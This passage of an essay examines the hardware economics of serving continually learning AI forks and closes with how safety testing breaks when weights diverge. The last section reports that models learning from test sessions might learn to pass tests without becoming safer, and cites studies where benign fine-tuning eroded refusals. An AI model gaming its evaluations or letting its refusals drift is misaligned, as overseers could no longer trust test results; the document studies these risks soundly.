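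Groq's chips hold even less, at 500 megabytes each. A rack of 256 has 128 gigabytes, so one fork of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need seven racks. To work within this limit, Nvidia keeps the KV caches and the attention calculation on Rubin GPUs and uses the Groq chips mainly for the experts. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) reports that this combination raises the maximum speed per user up to fivefold. But total output per watt falls as the Groq chips do more of the work, and GPUs remain the most efficient choice for customers who can accept slower responses.

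### Stacked memory and flash

Stacking memory on top of the processor, as DeepSeek has asked chip makers to do, would raise bandwidth without giving up so much capacity. Rubin would need about 8,750 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 456 times what it has, to reach a ratio of 1. A tenfold increase would lower the ratio to about 46, and the lone user's penalty would fall with it.

The stacked memory could be more SRAM or DRAM, the denser kind used in ordinary computers and in HBM. Both can withstand constant rewriting. Xie and colleagues report that Nvidia plans to bond extra SRAM onto a later Groq chip, and that Cerebras has shown a concept for bonding a whole wafer of DRAM onto its processor. They doubt the Cerebras design is close to working. The two wafers would have to stay joined as they heated and expanded, and the processor beneath already gives off more than 20 kilowatts of heat.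 Even if engineers solve this, the height of the stack limits how many forks it can hold.

A less ambitious change would be to spend less of each chip's cost on arithmetic and more on ordinary memory, as Yuan and Long (2026) argue in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*. They find that generating text uses only a few percent of a GPU's arithmetic capacity, except in large clusters that serve thousands of people at once, which only a handful of companies can run. They aim their proposal at smaller operators of shared models, but cheaper memory would also help the owner of a private fork.

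High-bandwidth flash would do the most to make storage cheap. Flash is the memory in phones and solid-state drives. In 2025 SanDisk announced plans to stack flash chips beside a processor, as is done with HBM, with similar bandwidth and 8 to 16 times the capacity. Four processors with this memory might hold 8 to 16 forks instead of one, which would cut the cost of keeping a fork loaded from $384 a day to between $24 and $48. Because the bandwidth would be similar, a lone user's tokens would still cost hundreds of times as much to generate as tokens in a full batch.

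Flash also wears out. A common type of cell survives a few thousand rewrites. With a limit of 3,000, the flash would last about eight years if a fork rewrote its weights every night, but only about two days if it rewrote them every minute. Flash would therefore suit forks that keep the day's experience in a cache or an adapter and rewrite their weights occasionally.

### Computing inside the memory

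Analog computing in memory removes the trip between memory and arithmetic units altogether. Each cell in a grid stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. The inputs arrive as voltages along the rows. The current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in a column add up by themselves:

output current = sum of (voltage × conductance)

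So the grid multiplies a whole matrix of weights by a set of inputs in one step. It uses each weight where it is stored, so adding a second user would require a second step and save nothing, which makes the ratio about 1, as in the brain.

These grids are still small. The *'AI hardware' directory* on the website of the essayist Gwern Branwen lists a 2022 chip with 64 cores of phase-change memory, which stores a value by melting a speck of material and letting it set in a different structure. Each core is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so the chip holds about 4 million weights. Storing DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take roughly 380,000 such chips. The cells are also difficult to rewrite, because setting one precisely can take several attempts and its value drifts afterwards. This is tolerable for a frozen network but a serious problem for one that learns through millions of tiny changes.

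Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely. They have many small processors, each with its own memory, and their artificial neurons stay idle until a signal arrives. In 2018 Intel presented one called Loihi that could change its own connections while running. In 2024 Intel built a research system called Hala Point from the next version of the chip. It has up to 128 billion synapses, about a twelfth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has weights. The chips meet the first and third requirements in principle. Their main weakness is that nobody has trained a network on them that can compete with a large language model, so it is hard to know how much storage a useful network would need.

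### Weights that can never change

Some companies are instead moving towards hardware that ties users even more closely to a shared model. Taalas, a start-up founded in 2023, builds a model's weights into the circuits of a chip. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, its HC1 chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3.1 8B. A GB200 has only enough memory bandwidth for about 2,000 tokens per second, even with half-byte weights.

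This chip needs no batch, but it can't learn. A new fork would require months of manufacturing and new masks, the templates a factory uses to print a chip. A reader of Erdil's post estimated that the masks would cost about $1 million, and another thought the full design would cost more. A large company might pay that once for a model trained on its own documents, but not every time the model learned something. Taalas says the chip accepts LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a model, so customers could still personalise it. Another reader suggested leaving spare write-once circuits on such chips for later updates.

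The start-up Etched took a different approach to specialised hardware. In a podcast quoted in the comments on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, the company described a transformer chip that would use batches of 2,500 where a GPU might use 64. The speaker concluded that inference would become centralised, much like training. Both designs can make business sense because most customers want the same few models to be faster or cheaper.

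### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, has described hardware that would make shared weights impossible. Digital chips follow instructions exactly, so the same weights give the same results on any copy of the chip. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton calls such weights immortal because they outlast the machine they run on. This exactness requires energy and very precise manufacturing.

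Hinton proposes giving up the ability to run the same weights on different chips. A factory could make cheap analog chips whose connections differ slightly in unknown ways, and each chip would learn to use its own peculiarities. Its weights would be useless on another chip, and what it had learned would be lost when it stopped working. Hinton calls this mortal computation and thinks it may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

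Backpropagation won't work on such a chip, because it requires an exact description of what the network did. Hinton's forward-forward method needs no such description. The chip processes real data and then false data, and each layer adjusts its weights to respond strongly to the first and weakly to the second. In one form, the strength of a layer's response is

goodness = y₁² + y₂² + … + yₙ²

where each y is the activity of one artificial neuron. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, this method made 1.36% errors, compared with about 1.4% for ordinary backpropagation, but it went through the data three times as often. Hinton used simulated networks with at most a few million connections. On several other small problems the method generalised slightly less well, and Hinton expects backpropagation to remain the better choice wherever power is plentiful.

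Knowledge would have to pass between mortal chips by teaching, as it does between people. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, says that an old machine could pass its knowledge to a younger one by distillation, in which the younger machine learns to match the probabilities that the old one gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. This transfers much more per example than the right answers alone, but it is far slower than copying a file. If a new chip needed a trillion tokens of training and could process 10,000 per second, the training would take about three years, whereas GPUs in the same rack can copy DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 0.3 seconds.

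Mortal computation would therefore reverse the economics of batching. Every machine would learn separately, whether or not its owner wanted that, and machines could not pool their learning by exchanging weight changes. But because digital models are so easy to copy, mortal chips would have to be extremely cheap to build and run before anyone chose them for work that a shared model could do. They seem better suited to robots and small devices, which may have only a few watts of power available.

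### What people expected in 2023, and what arrived

Readers who replied to Erdil's post in 2023 thought a solution was about ten years away or more. Jacob Cannell wrote that neuromorphic computing had looked exciting in about 2010 and still seemed "about a decade away". Another reader expected it to take a decade or so to agree on the best technology for computing in memory, and thought that scaling it up could easily take another decade, which would put volume production in about 2043.

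Cannell also thought that investors had wasted a lot of money on start-ups that put large amounts of SRAM on a chip. In his view the approach did not work yet, and Nvidia understood why. Large deals with two such start-ups have since made this view look wrong. 3DTested (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion licensing and hiring deal with Groq in December 2025 and planned to ship the first resulting chip in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, to be ready by 2028, and accounts for nearly all of Cerebras's $24.6 billion in outstanding orders.

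Both deals aim to make shared models faster for their users. The longer-range forecasts about neuromorphic chips and computing in memory still look reasonable after three years, since neither technology runs a leading language model commercially. But in Cannell's forecasts such hardware has stayed a decade away for thirteen years, and it may stay that far off for longer.

### From a laboratory device to a factory

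How long new hardware takes depends mainly on whether it needs a new kind of memory. If it does, it has to go through roughly these stages:

1. A laboratory shows that a single memory cell works.
2. Researchers build a grid of cells and a test chip around it.
3. A factory learns to make billions of cells with few defects, and tests how long they last.
4. A company designs a product, which takes two to three years by Hooker's estimate.
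5. Programmers write the software, and early customers try the product.
6. The manufacturer builds enough capacity for large orders.

A design that uses existing memory and an existing factory process can begin at the fourth stage. Taalas took this route and had a demonstration chip in about three years. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports that the company planned to start deploying a denser second generation by the end of 2026. Cerebras also used ordinary SRAM, but it had to invent ways to power, cool and connect a whole wafer. AI Central's *Cerebras* reports that the company started in 2016 and had a product by 2019, but won its largest deal only recently. It therefore took three years to reach a first product and about seven more to win large orders.

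New ways of packaging existing memory have taken about as long. AMD and its partners worked on HBM for roughly seven years before the first graphics card to use it went on sale in 2015, and AI made it a major product only several years later.

New kinds of memory cell have a worse record. In 2008 HP demonstrated a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. HP hoped to sell memory based on it by 2013, but no such product reached the market. Intel and Micron put another new memory, 3D XPoint, into production, and Intel sold it from 2017. It never became cheap enough to displace its rivals, and Intel began closing the business in 2022.

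Chips built specifically for continual learning are still at an early stage. *TinyCL* (Ressa, Marchisio and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for robots and other small machines that can run a network, train it and replay old examples to prevent forgetting. The team estimated the chip's performance with standard design software and did not manufacture it. In simulation, it trained a very small image network 58 times as fast as an Nvidia GPU from 2016 while using 86 milliwatts. A GPU is a poor match for a network that small, so the comparison is weak evidence about large models. But the work does show that the circuits for learning aren't the hard part. The design has only 72 multipliers and fits in less than 5 square millimetres, whereas a large model would need thousands of times as much memory as the chip has.

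### Why it might go faster

Past durations come from a time when running neural networks for one user at high speed earned little money, but it now earns a great deal. Xie and colleagues report that 80% of their firm's AI spending in April 2026 went to a fast mode that cost six times the normal price. Cerebras says it will double its speed every year and has a target of 20 times the throughput by 2027. Nvidia announced its first Groq chip three months after the deal, and the chip displaced one of Nvidia's own designs from its plans. To sell speed, a company has to raise bandwidth, which also helps private forks.

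Commercial demand only partly overlaps with what private forks need. A customer who wants speed from a shared model can split the cost of expensive memory among hundreds of users, while the owner of a private fork pays for all of it. The market therefore favors fast memory over cheap memory. Long conversations create some demand for cheap memory to hold KV caches, which is probably the best commercial reason to expect stacked DRAM or flash.

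AI could also shorten chip design. Google researchers reported in 2021 that an AI system could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months, although other researchers disputed the comparison. Nvidia's ChipNeMo project adapted language models to chip design in 2023. Today's models are far more capable and could do much more of the work, including designing circuits, checking for errors and writing the software that new hardware usually lacks.

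The time saved depends on how much of a project is design. If D is the time for design and software, s is how many times faster AI makes that work, and F is the time for manufacturing and physical tests, the total is

T = D / s + F

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and 12 months to manufacture and test. If AI makes the design ten times as fast, the total falls from 30 months to about 14. Even if design were instant, the chip would still take 12 months. A new memory technology takes much longer to manufacture and test, because factories take years to build and engineers have to test whether cells survive years of use. AI may help there too, by proposing better materials and finding learning methods that tolerate imperfect cells, which might make some of the most difficult manufacturing unnecessary.

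### A delay of 3, 10 or 20 years

Suppose suitable hardware went on sale in three years, at the end of 2029. It would almost certainly use existing memory in a new arrangement, such as DRAM stacked on a processor, because nothing else could get through the remaining stages in time. The argument from batching would then matter only briefly, because a good method for continual learning might itself take a year or two to arrive and spread, and by then the first chips that could run private forks cheaply would be close to release. Providers would still own many GPUs, which Xie and colleagues expect to last five years or more, so shared models would remain the cheapest option into the 2030s.

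A delay of ten years would fit Cannell's forecast for neuromorphic chips and the time Cerebras took from its founding to large orders. Data centres would go through two generations of equipment in that time. If AI as capable as a skilled professional arrives in that period, it will run on hardware that favours shared weights, and people will first learn to use and regulate it in that form. Developers would have ten years to improve adapters, long contexts and pooled learning, so the new chips would face much stronger competition than a private fork does today.

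The more cautious reader of Erdil's post expected computing in memory to take about 20 years. If the delay is that long, hardware would have a lasting effect on how AI develops. Companies might never find out how well private forks work, because so few people could afford to try them at scale. But such a long delay assumes that AI does little to speed up research on materials and manufacturing, which looks less plausible than it did in 2023.

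The hardware seems more likely to improve gradually than to arrive all at once. Stacked memory could plausibly reduce the lone user's penalty from hundreds to tens within three to ten years, which would let small firms afford forks long before individuals can. Matching the brain on all three requirements probably needs a new kind of memory cell, and past experience suggests that developing one would take more than ten years, if it succeeds at all.

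## How many separate AI systems would these costs allow?

On present hardware, a fork runs cheaply only when thousands of conversations use it at once. Total AI traffic worldwide therefore limits how many forks can run cheaply. Comparing that limit with the number of AI systems today requires deciding what counts as one system.

### Four ways to count

The first way to count AI systems is to count sets of weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds and considers them very similar, because their developers trained them on roughly the same data. Less prominent models are far more numerous. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers in late 2025. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of different networks. Xinhua's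 *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports over 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, more than one for every person alive, so most must be repeat copies of the same files.

Counting instances gives a much larger number. By the estimate below, roughly 10 million conversations were receiving new text at any moment in early 2026.

A third way is to count persistent agents, which keep a memory from one session to the next. Two agents that run on the same weights count as separate if each has its own notes or adapter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the Gemini app has passed 1 billion users. If the app kept notes on each of them, it would have a billion persistent agents running on only a few sets of weights.

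The fourth way is to count owners, the organisations that decide how a system changes and who may use it. If one provider ran a thousand forks for a thousand companies and kept control of them all, counting by weights would give a thousand systems and counting by owner would give one. Computing capacity is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

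Counting instances also raises a philosophical problem. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) supposes that the computation behind one chat would be conscious if it ran by itself, and asks how many minds a GPU cluster would then contain, given that it interweaves the computations for many chats. Shiller uses debates about personal identity to develop two answers, one that allows many minds in a cluster and one that allows at most one. Shiller finds both coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them. The engineering of a batch doesn't settle the question either, because a single operation multiplies every user's numbers by the same weights, but one user's numbers don't affect another user's result.

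### How many conversations run at once

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Most of these are input tokens, but the batch size depends only on the conversations for which the model is generating text. If T is the total number of tokens per second, i is the number of input tokens for each output token, and v is the speed at which each conversation receives text, then

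sequences at once = T / ((1 + i) × v)

The value of i depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI uses 8 for general use, 25 for typical coding agents and 128 for long agent sessions. Alan D. Thompson (2026), who tracks the output of AI companies, assumes 3 for chat.

Estimates of v also vary. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that users find acceptable. An article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), reports measured averages of 78 tokens per second for Chinese models and 113 for foreign ones in August 2026. The table uses 50, as in the earlier examples. Its last two columns divide the number of sequences by Patel's batch size for DeepSeek-V3 and by the larger one calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

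| Input tokens per output token | Output tokens per second (millions) | Sequences at once (millions) | Forks at 2,400 sequences each | Forks at 9,800 sequences each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,250 | 25 | 10,400 | 2,600 |
| 8 | 556 | 11 | 4,600 | 1,100 |
| 25 | 192 | 3.8 | 1,600 | 390 |
| 128 | 39 | 0.8 | 320 | 80 |

For general use, the result is close to 10 million sequences. At 2,400 sequences per fork, that is enough for about 4,000 efficient forks.

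Servers can run efficiently with smaller batches if they process other users' prompts with the arithmetic capacity that text generation leaves idle. Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, a model with 1 trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. For generation alone, the earlier formula gives an efficient batch of about 9,800. Epoch AI found that about 870 conversations were enough to use the rack's full arithmetic capacity when prompts had 8,000 tokens and replies had 1,000, and that 130 were enough when prompts had 25,000 tokens.

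At those batch sizes, the traffic in the table's second and third rows could fill about 13,000 and 30,000 forks, respectively. These estimates are probably too high, because agents often resend the same text and the server can reuse its cache instead of processing that text again. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that 80% of agents' input tokens come from a cache.

Traffic has also grown since that estimate. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts China's volume in June at over 500 trillion tokens a day, or 5.8 billion per second, which is more than Epoch AI's figure for the whole world. Epoch AI says traffic has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, the world total would reach about 30 billion tokens per second by December 2026. Thompson's projection of 600 trillion output tokens a day by the end of the year implies almost the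 same total, but it also assumes tenfold growth, so it adds little support. At 30 billion tokens per second, every number in the table after the first column would be six times as large.

The calculation also assumes that traffic divides evenly among the forks, which it would not. Suppose that 100,000 organisations share the 10 million sequences, and that the second largest has half as many as the largest, the third a third as many, and so on. The largest would then have about 830,000 sequences. About 340 organisations would have at least 2,400, and only 84 would have at least 9,800. With six times the traffic, those numbers would rise to about 2,100 and 500. Hundreds or a few thousand efficient company forks are therefore more realistic than tens of thousands.

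Some organisations already have enough traffic to fill a private fork. Thompson lists a report that Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens of Anthropic's Claude in 30 days. At 25 input tokens per output token, that is an average of about 18,000 sequences at once, nearly enough to fill two forks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Thompson also lists a report that a single OpenAI employee used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, which by the same method is an average of about 180 sequences at once. A private fork of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with that much traffic would cost roughly 55 times as much per token as the public service, compared with 290 times for someone with one conversation.

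Even if people accept the inefficiency, the number of chips limits how many forks can run. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had sold 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025, together about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. A GB300 rack can hold 18 forks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a GB200 rack, which has less memory, can hold 14. If all these racks did nothing else, they could keep about 750,000 forks loaded, fewer than one for every thousand users of the Gemini app. Present hardware therefore can't support a large private fork for every person, but it could support one for each of many companies.

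### Why there are so few leading models now

Serving costs would allow hundreds of models to compete, because a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only about 0.1% of the 11 million sequences in the table to fill its batch. These costs therefore don't explain why there are fewer than five prominent models.

Training is a much larger barrier. The biggest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On H100s running at a third of their top eight-bit speed, that would take about 210 million chip-hours, or $840 million at $4 an hour, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Renting a GB300 rack to serve a finished model costs about $2.5 million a year at the same hourly price per chip, so the money spent on training would rent one rack for more than 300 years. The barrier is also rising, because the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold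 a year since 2020.

The number of models built from open weights supports this explanation. Anyone who downloads an open model avoids the cost of the original training, and companies such as Cursor have built their own models from open ones. Many of the models on OpenRouter exist because their makers started from someone else's weights. Few of them rival the leading models, but the number of models rises quickly once the most expensive step is free.

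A shortage of chips for serving doesn't explain the small number of AI systems either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic used only a small fraction of them. But money and chips are not enough to produce a leading model. Meta has plenty of both and trains its own models, yet its staff used trillions of Claude tokens. Skilled researchers, good data and experience from earlier models must matter too.

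With continual learning, the cost of serving would become the main limit on how many forks people could afford. A fork starts from weights that already work, so the only training its owner pays for is updates, which are cheap compared with a full training run. Today, the cost of serving has little effect on the number of leading models.

### Many minds, few owners?

Batching gives a mid-sized provider a large advantage over a hobbyist, but gives a very large provider little further advantage over a mid-sized one. Ege Erdil suggested in 2023 that the savings from batching might let a few providers dominate the market, but he thought a provider might need a million customers, and the Gemini app alone has about a thousand times that many users. If a few companies do dominate, training costs are a more likely reason.

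Patel expects continual learning to strengthen the leaders in another way, because the company with the best model attracts the most demanding work, learns from it and improves further. A company that keeps its best model to itself falls behind in experience. Patel's example is Mythos, which Anthropic used internally from February 2026 and released in June. In those four months, a competitor with a slightly worse model could have been learning from public use.

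Patel also expects customers to find it harder to switch providers. Today a programmer can begin a project with OpenAI's coding agent and finish it with Anthropic's. Once a model has spent months learning how a company works, Patel argues, replacing it is like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. The provider can then charge more. Companies will try to avoid this dependence, but Patel thinks providers will offer discounts to customers who let a model train on their work, and may withhold the best models from those who refuse.

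Suppose a fork raises the output of 50 people at a firm by 5%, and their time is worth $60 an hour. The gain is $300,000 a year. If the firm switched to a rival whose model improved steadily and took six months to reach the same level, it would lose half of six months' gain, or $75,000. The first provider could therefore raise its total charges by roughly $75,000 before switching became worthwhile.

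The loss would be much smaller if the firm had kept its transcripts. At 260,000 tokens per person per day, 50 people would produce about 3.3 billion tokens in a working year. Training a new fork on them once would cost about $1,600 at the prices used earlier for pooled updates. One pass might not teach the new model everything, and the old model may have learned from practice that left no useful record. But the calculation suggests that lock-in would depend less on computing costs than on who holds the data and whether the contract allows a competitor's model to train on it.

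Under Patel's predictions, the number of AI systems therefore depends on whether one counts models or providers. Thousands of companies might have models that reason differently because they learned from different work, while two or three providers own the base models and run all the forks. Providers might also combine what the forks have learned into the main model. Patel expects this to be harder than updating one customer's weights but thinks someone will eventually solve it. The number of distinct networks could then rise as forks diverge and fall each time a provider merges them.

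In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan asks how many models there will be, how often they will update and how large the updates will be. Chan proposes two scenarios for discussion. In one, every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about its business and updates every minute. In the other, half of all adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

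The company scenario needs only 500 forks. At Meta's rate of use, a company with about 11,000 employees would run 2,400 sequences at once, and one with 47,000 would run 9,800. Many Fortune 500 companies are that large, though few are likely to use AI as heavily as Meta. Training on 96 GB300 chips all year would cost each company about $3.4 million, which companies of that size could afford.

Updating every minute would multiply the cost of serving by about 22, going by the earlier figures for pooled learning, because every open conversation would have to be reread after each update. If the 93% saving measured on small models also held for large ones, the multiple would still be about 2.5. Updating every few hours would avoid most of the extra cost, and few businesses change fast enough to notice the difference.

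The personal scenario involves about 3 billion people. If each had a full fork of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and used it for ten minutes a day, the chips for those minutes alone would cost $8 billion a day, or nearly $3 trillion a year. Adapters make the scenario far cheaper. Storing 3 billion adapters of the median size for a small model would cost about $5 million a month. The world would then have 3 billion AI systems if we count persistent agents or adapters, but it might have only one if we count full sets of weights.

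Debates about much more capable AI often use different categories. A singleton is one AI system that controls everything important. In an oligopoly, a few powerful systems compete and cooperate, and in a third kind of future there is a large population of AIs of roughly similar power. Which of these comes about depends mostly on things other than the cost of a batch:

- how far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals, compared with how long an AI needs to improve itself substantially
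- whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder
- whether attacking a rival's computers is easier than defending them
- whether weaker AIs and their owners join forces against the strongest

We can infer little from batching about how power would be divided. A singleton could consist of one set of weights with millions of instances, or of thousands of forks that all work towards the same goal. Five rival companies could run five models or five thousand. Hardware would have some influence on the division of power, since an AI that tries to build a better successor has to wait for chips, electricity and training.

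### People who would accept the inefficiency

Some people will pay more for a model that nobody else can read or control. The most detailed proposal for these people is *Guardian Angels*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen (2026). Branwen wants each person to have a model trained on their emails, notes and conversations to imitate their values and judgement. Whenever the model is unsure, it asks a question and trains on the answer, so that it need not repeat mistakes.

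Branwen estimates that the extra training makes such a model more than three times as expensive per token as a frozen one, and acknowledges that it would also be hard to batch. Branwen proposes a budget of over $1,000 a month in 2026, initially for researchers, executives and others for whom that is a small price. This could include a GPU for each person, which Branwen argues need not be wasteful if the GPU is busy day and night carrying out the owner's tasks, supervising other agents and preparing better questions.

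Even a GPU that is busy all day is inefficient unless its tasks run in parallel, as they would if the model supervised hundreds of agents with the same weights. A smaller model would also help, and Branwen expects a model trained on one person could be smaller than a general one and need less context.

Memory is a harder problem for the plan. The first prototype is meant to have fewer than 100 billion weights. A 100-billion-weight model fits on one H100 at half a byte per weight, but training all its weights in the usual way takes 1.6 terabytes of memory, or 20 H100s. At $4 an hour each, running them continuously would cost $58,000 a month. One H100 has enough memory to train a model with at most 5 billion weights this way. The plan can meet its budget with adapters, occasional updates on rented chips or a training method that needs less memory, but probably not by updating every weight of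 a large model after every token.

If everyone who wanted such a model needed the equivalent of one H100, the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 would be enough for 0.2% of the world's population, with none left for anyone else. Selling these models could still be a good business and would create far more separately learning systems than the company forks would, but at that price only a small minority of people would have one.

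One argument for running a model oneself is that people in the United States lose much of their constitutional protection for data they hand to a company. But Branwen expects most people to dislike maintaining servers, and points out that houses have limited electricity, unreliable internet connections and burglars. He therefore favours dedicated, tamper-resistant machines in a data centre that communicate with the user over an encrypted connection. People would then have private weights without owning the hardware.

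Devices that people already own are different, because almost nothing is lost when their arithmetic capacity goes unused. A phone's processor is idle for most of the day and has no other customers to serve. Suppose a phone can read 60 gigabytes per second from memory. A model with 3 billion half-byte weights takes up 1.5 gigabytes, so the phone could generate up to 40 tokens per second. Training all the weights would take 48 gigabytes of memory, more than a phone has, but training an adapter with 30 million weights would take only about half a gigabyte on top of the model and the intermediate results.

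Billions of small models could therefore learn separately on phones and laptops without incurring the penalty for private weights. Such models may already do a lot of work that nobody measures. Thompson notes that counts of AI output mostly omit what Apple's and Samsung's models generate on people's devices. But these models are much less capable than the shared ones in data centres, so people are likely to keep sending difficult work to the shared models. Most separately learning systems would then be on phones, while a few sets of shared weights would still handle most of the difficult work.

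### When a hundredfold penalty becomes affordable

Falling prices are the strongest reason to doubt that the number of forks will stay small. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. At the slowest of those rates, a private fork that costs 100 times as much as a shared model of the same ability would, in about two years, cost what the shared model costs now.

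The penalty may already be affordable for professional work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* assumes that an agent uses about 10 million tokens for a day's work, which costs about $10 at about $1 per million. A hundredfold penalty would raise this to $1,000, about twice the $480 that a worker at $60 an hour earns in eight hours. If costs fell ninefold over the following year, the agent would then cost $111 a day.

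Even the $1,000 is too high, because most of an agent's tokens are input, which can be processed efficiently even for a single user. Renting the four chips for a private fork of DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs $128 for eight hours, however much the agent uses them. With 25 input tokens for every output token, the agent would generate about 385,000 tokens in its working day. The fork could generate that many in 15 minutes at 430 tokens per second. The $128 covers only hardware, while the provider's $10 price includes profit, so the true cost ratio is somewhat higher than 13. But a company that would otherwise pay $480 for the work could afford the fork.

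Forks may still be expensive despite the fall in costs, because that fall applies to a fixed level of ability and customers tend to move on to better models. Chinese providers' average price, adjusted to make services comparable, rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 in 2026, according to 金融界. The advances that make forks cheaper also make shared models cheaper, so a fork still has to be worth many times more per token than a shared model.

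Chips may become scarcer as well. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate text grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand has been growing about tenfold. Professionals who could afford $128 a day for a fork would then have to outbid other buyers of the same hardware. A provider can use a GB300 rack to keep 18 private forks loaded or to serve thousands of people from one shared model. It will choose the forks only if their 18 owners pay as much as those thousands combined.

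## What changes for safety testing if AIs share weights or diverge?

A safety test covers one set of weights, and its result applies to a user only if that user's model has the same weights, which is usually the case today. A developer runs standard tests on a new model, red teams (people who try to make it misbehave) look for what those tests missed, and every instance then runs on the tested weights. With daily updates or thousands of forks, the weights people use would no longer be the ones that were tested.

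### What a test covers in three deployments

This example compares five frozen models that each get a new version every three months, one shared model that learns from its users every day, and 2,000 company forks that each learn every day. Suppose a full test consists of 10,000 automated prompts with 1,000-token replies, plus 500 hours of expert work at $100 an hour. At the prices used earlier, generating the 10 million tokens costs about $1.56 on a shared model. On a fork it costs only about $7.50, because testers can run 500 prompts at once and avoid most of the extra cost of serving a single user.

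| Deployment | What a test before release covers | How long the result is strictly valid | Tests per year | Automated part per year | Expert part per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five frozen models | The weights every user gets | Three months | 20 | $31 | $1 million |
| One shared model, updated daily | The first day's weights | One day | 365 | $570 | $18 million |
| 2,000 forks, updated daily | Their common starting point | One day, for one fork | 730,000 | $5.5 million | $36.5 billion |

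Grading the replies would add to the cost of automated testing, which would still be affordable for thousands of forks, but expert testing at that scale would be too expensive for anyone. How often experts are needed depends on how much an update changes a model's behaviour.

### Methods that assume a fixed model

Chan describes two groups of safety methods that rely on the model staying the same. The first is the testing behind model cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model. European and American rules or guidelines require or recommend these reports. Chan considers current tests too expensive to repeat continually, but in the example above, this is true only of the expert work.

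The other is the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Chan says developers cannot repeat this stage because it is too large and expensive. That claim seems too strong for small updates, since Cursor updates Composer by reinforcement learning about every five hours. But Cursor's rewards come from how programmers respond to code, and similar feedback on honesty or harm would be harder to collect.

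Chan suggests two methods that might still work if a model keeps learning after release. An online classifier is a separate program that checks requests and replies while the model is in use, so it doesn't depend on what the model was like at release. Metamorphic testing checks that changing an irrelevant detail of the input leaves the output the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws at night just as it does by day. A tester can check this without knowing the right answer in each case, even after the laws change. However, the test would miss a car that broke the law equally by day and at night. When Chan gave the talk, nobody had applied either method to continual learning, and Chan doubts that they would be enough.

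If a model learns from its test sessions, frequent testing may also teach it to pass the tests without becoming safer. A developer can leave its own tests out of the training data, but it may not recognise tests that outsiders run through the ordinary service.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that learning in deployment can erase safety training, because the same weights hold a model's skills and its refusals. In its example, a coding assistant refuses to help with a security exploit, and users reply that they are security professionals, most of them truthfully. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it.

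The essay suggests several responses:

- a limit on how far a model may drift from its tested version before someone tests it again
- detailed logs of what the model has learned
- separate parts of the network for safety behaviour and for new learning
- continuous certification in place of a single approval

It acknowledges that none of these is fully developed.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

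The coding assistant is hypothetical, but experiments with ordinary fine-tuning show similar losses. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models on harmless datasets, mostly with adapters and for only 200 steps. They gave each of the 138 resulting models 288 harmful requests. In 84 of them, the share of requests fulfilled had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

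Before adapter training, Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on general instructions or programming, it fulfilled between 34% and 59%, but training on school mathematics or medical questions left its refusals intact. When Cao and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A test of one fork is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both learned from the same data.

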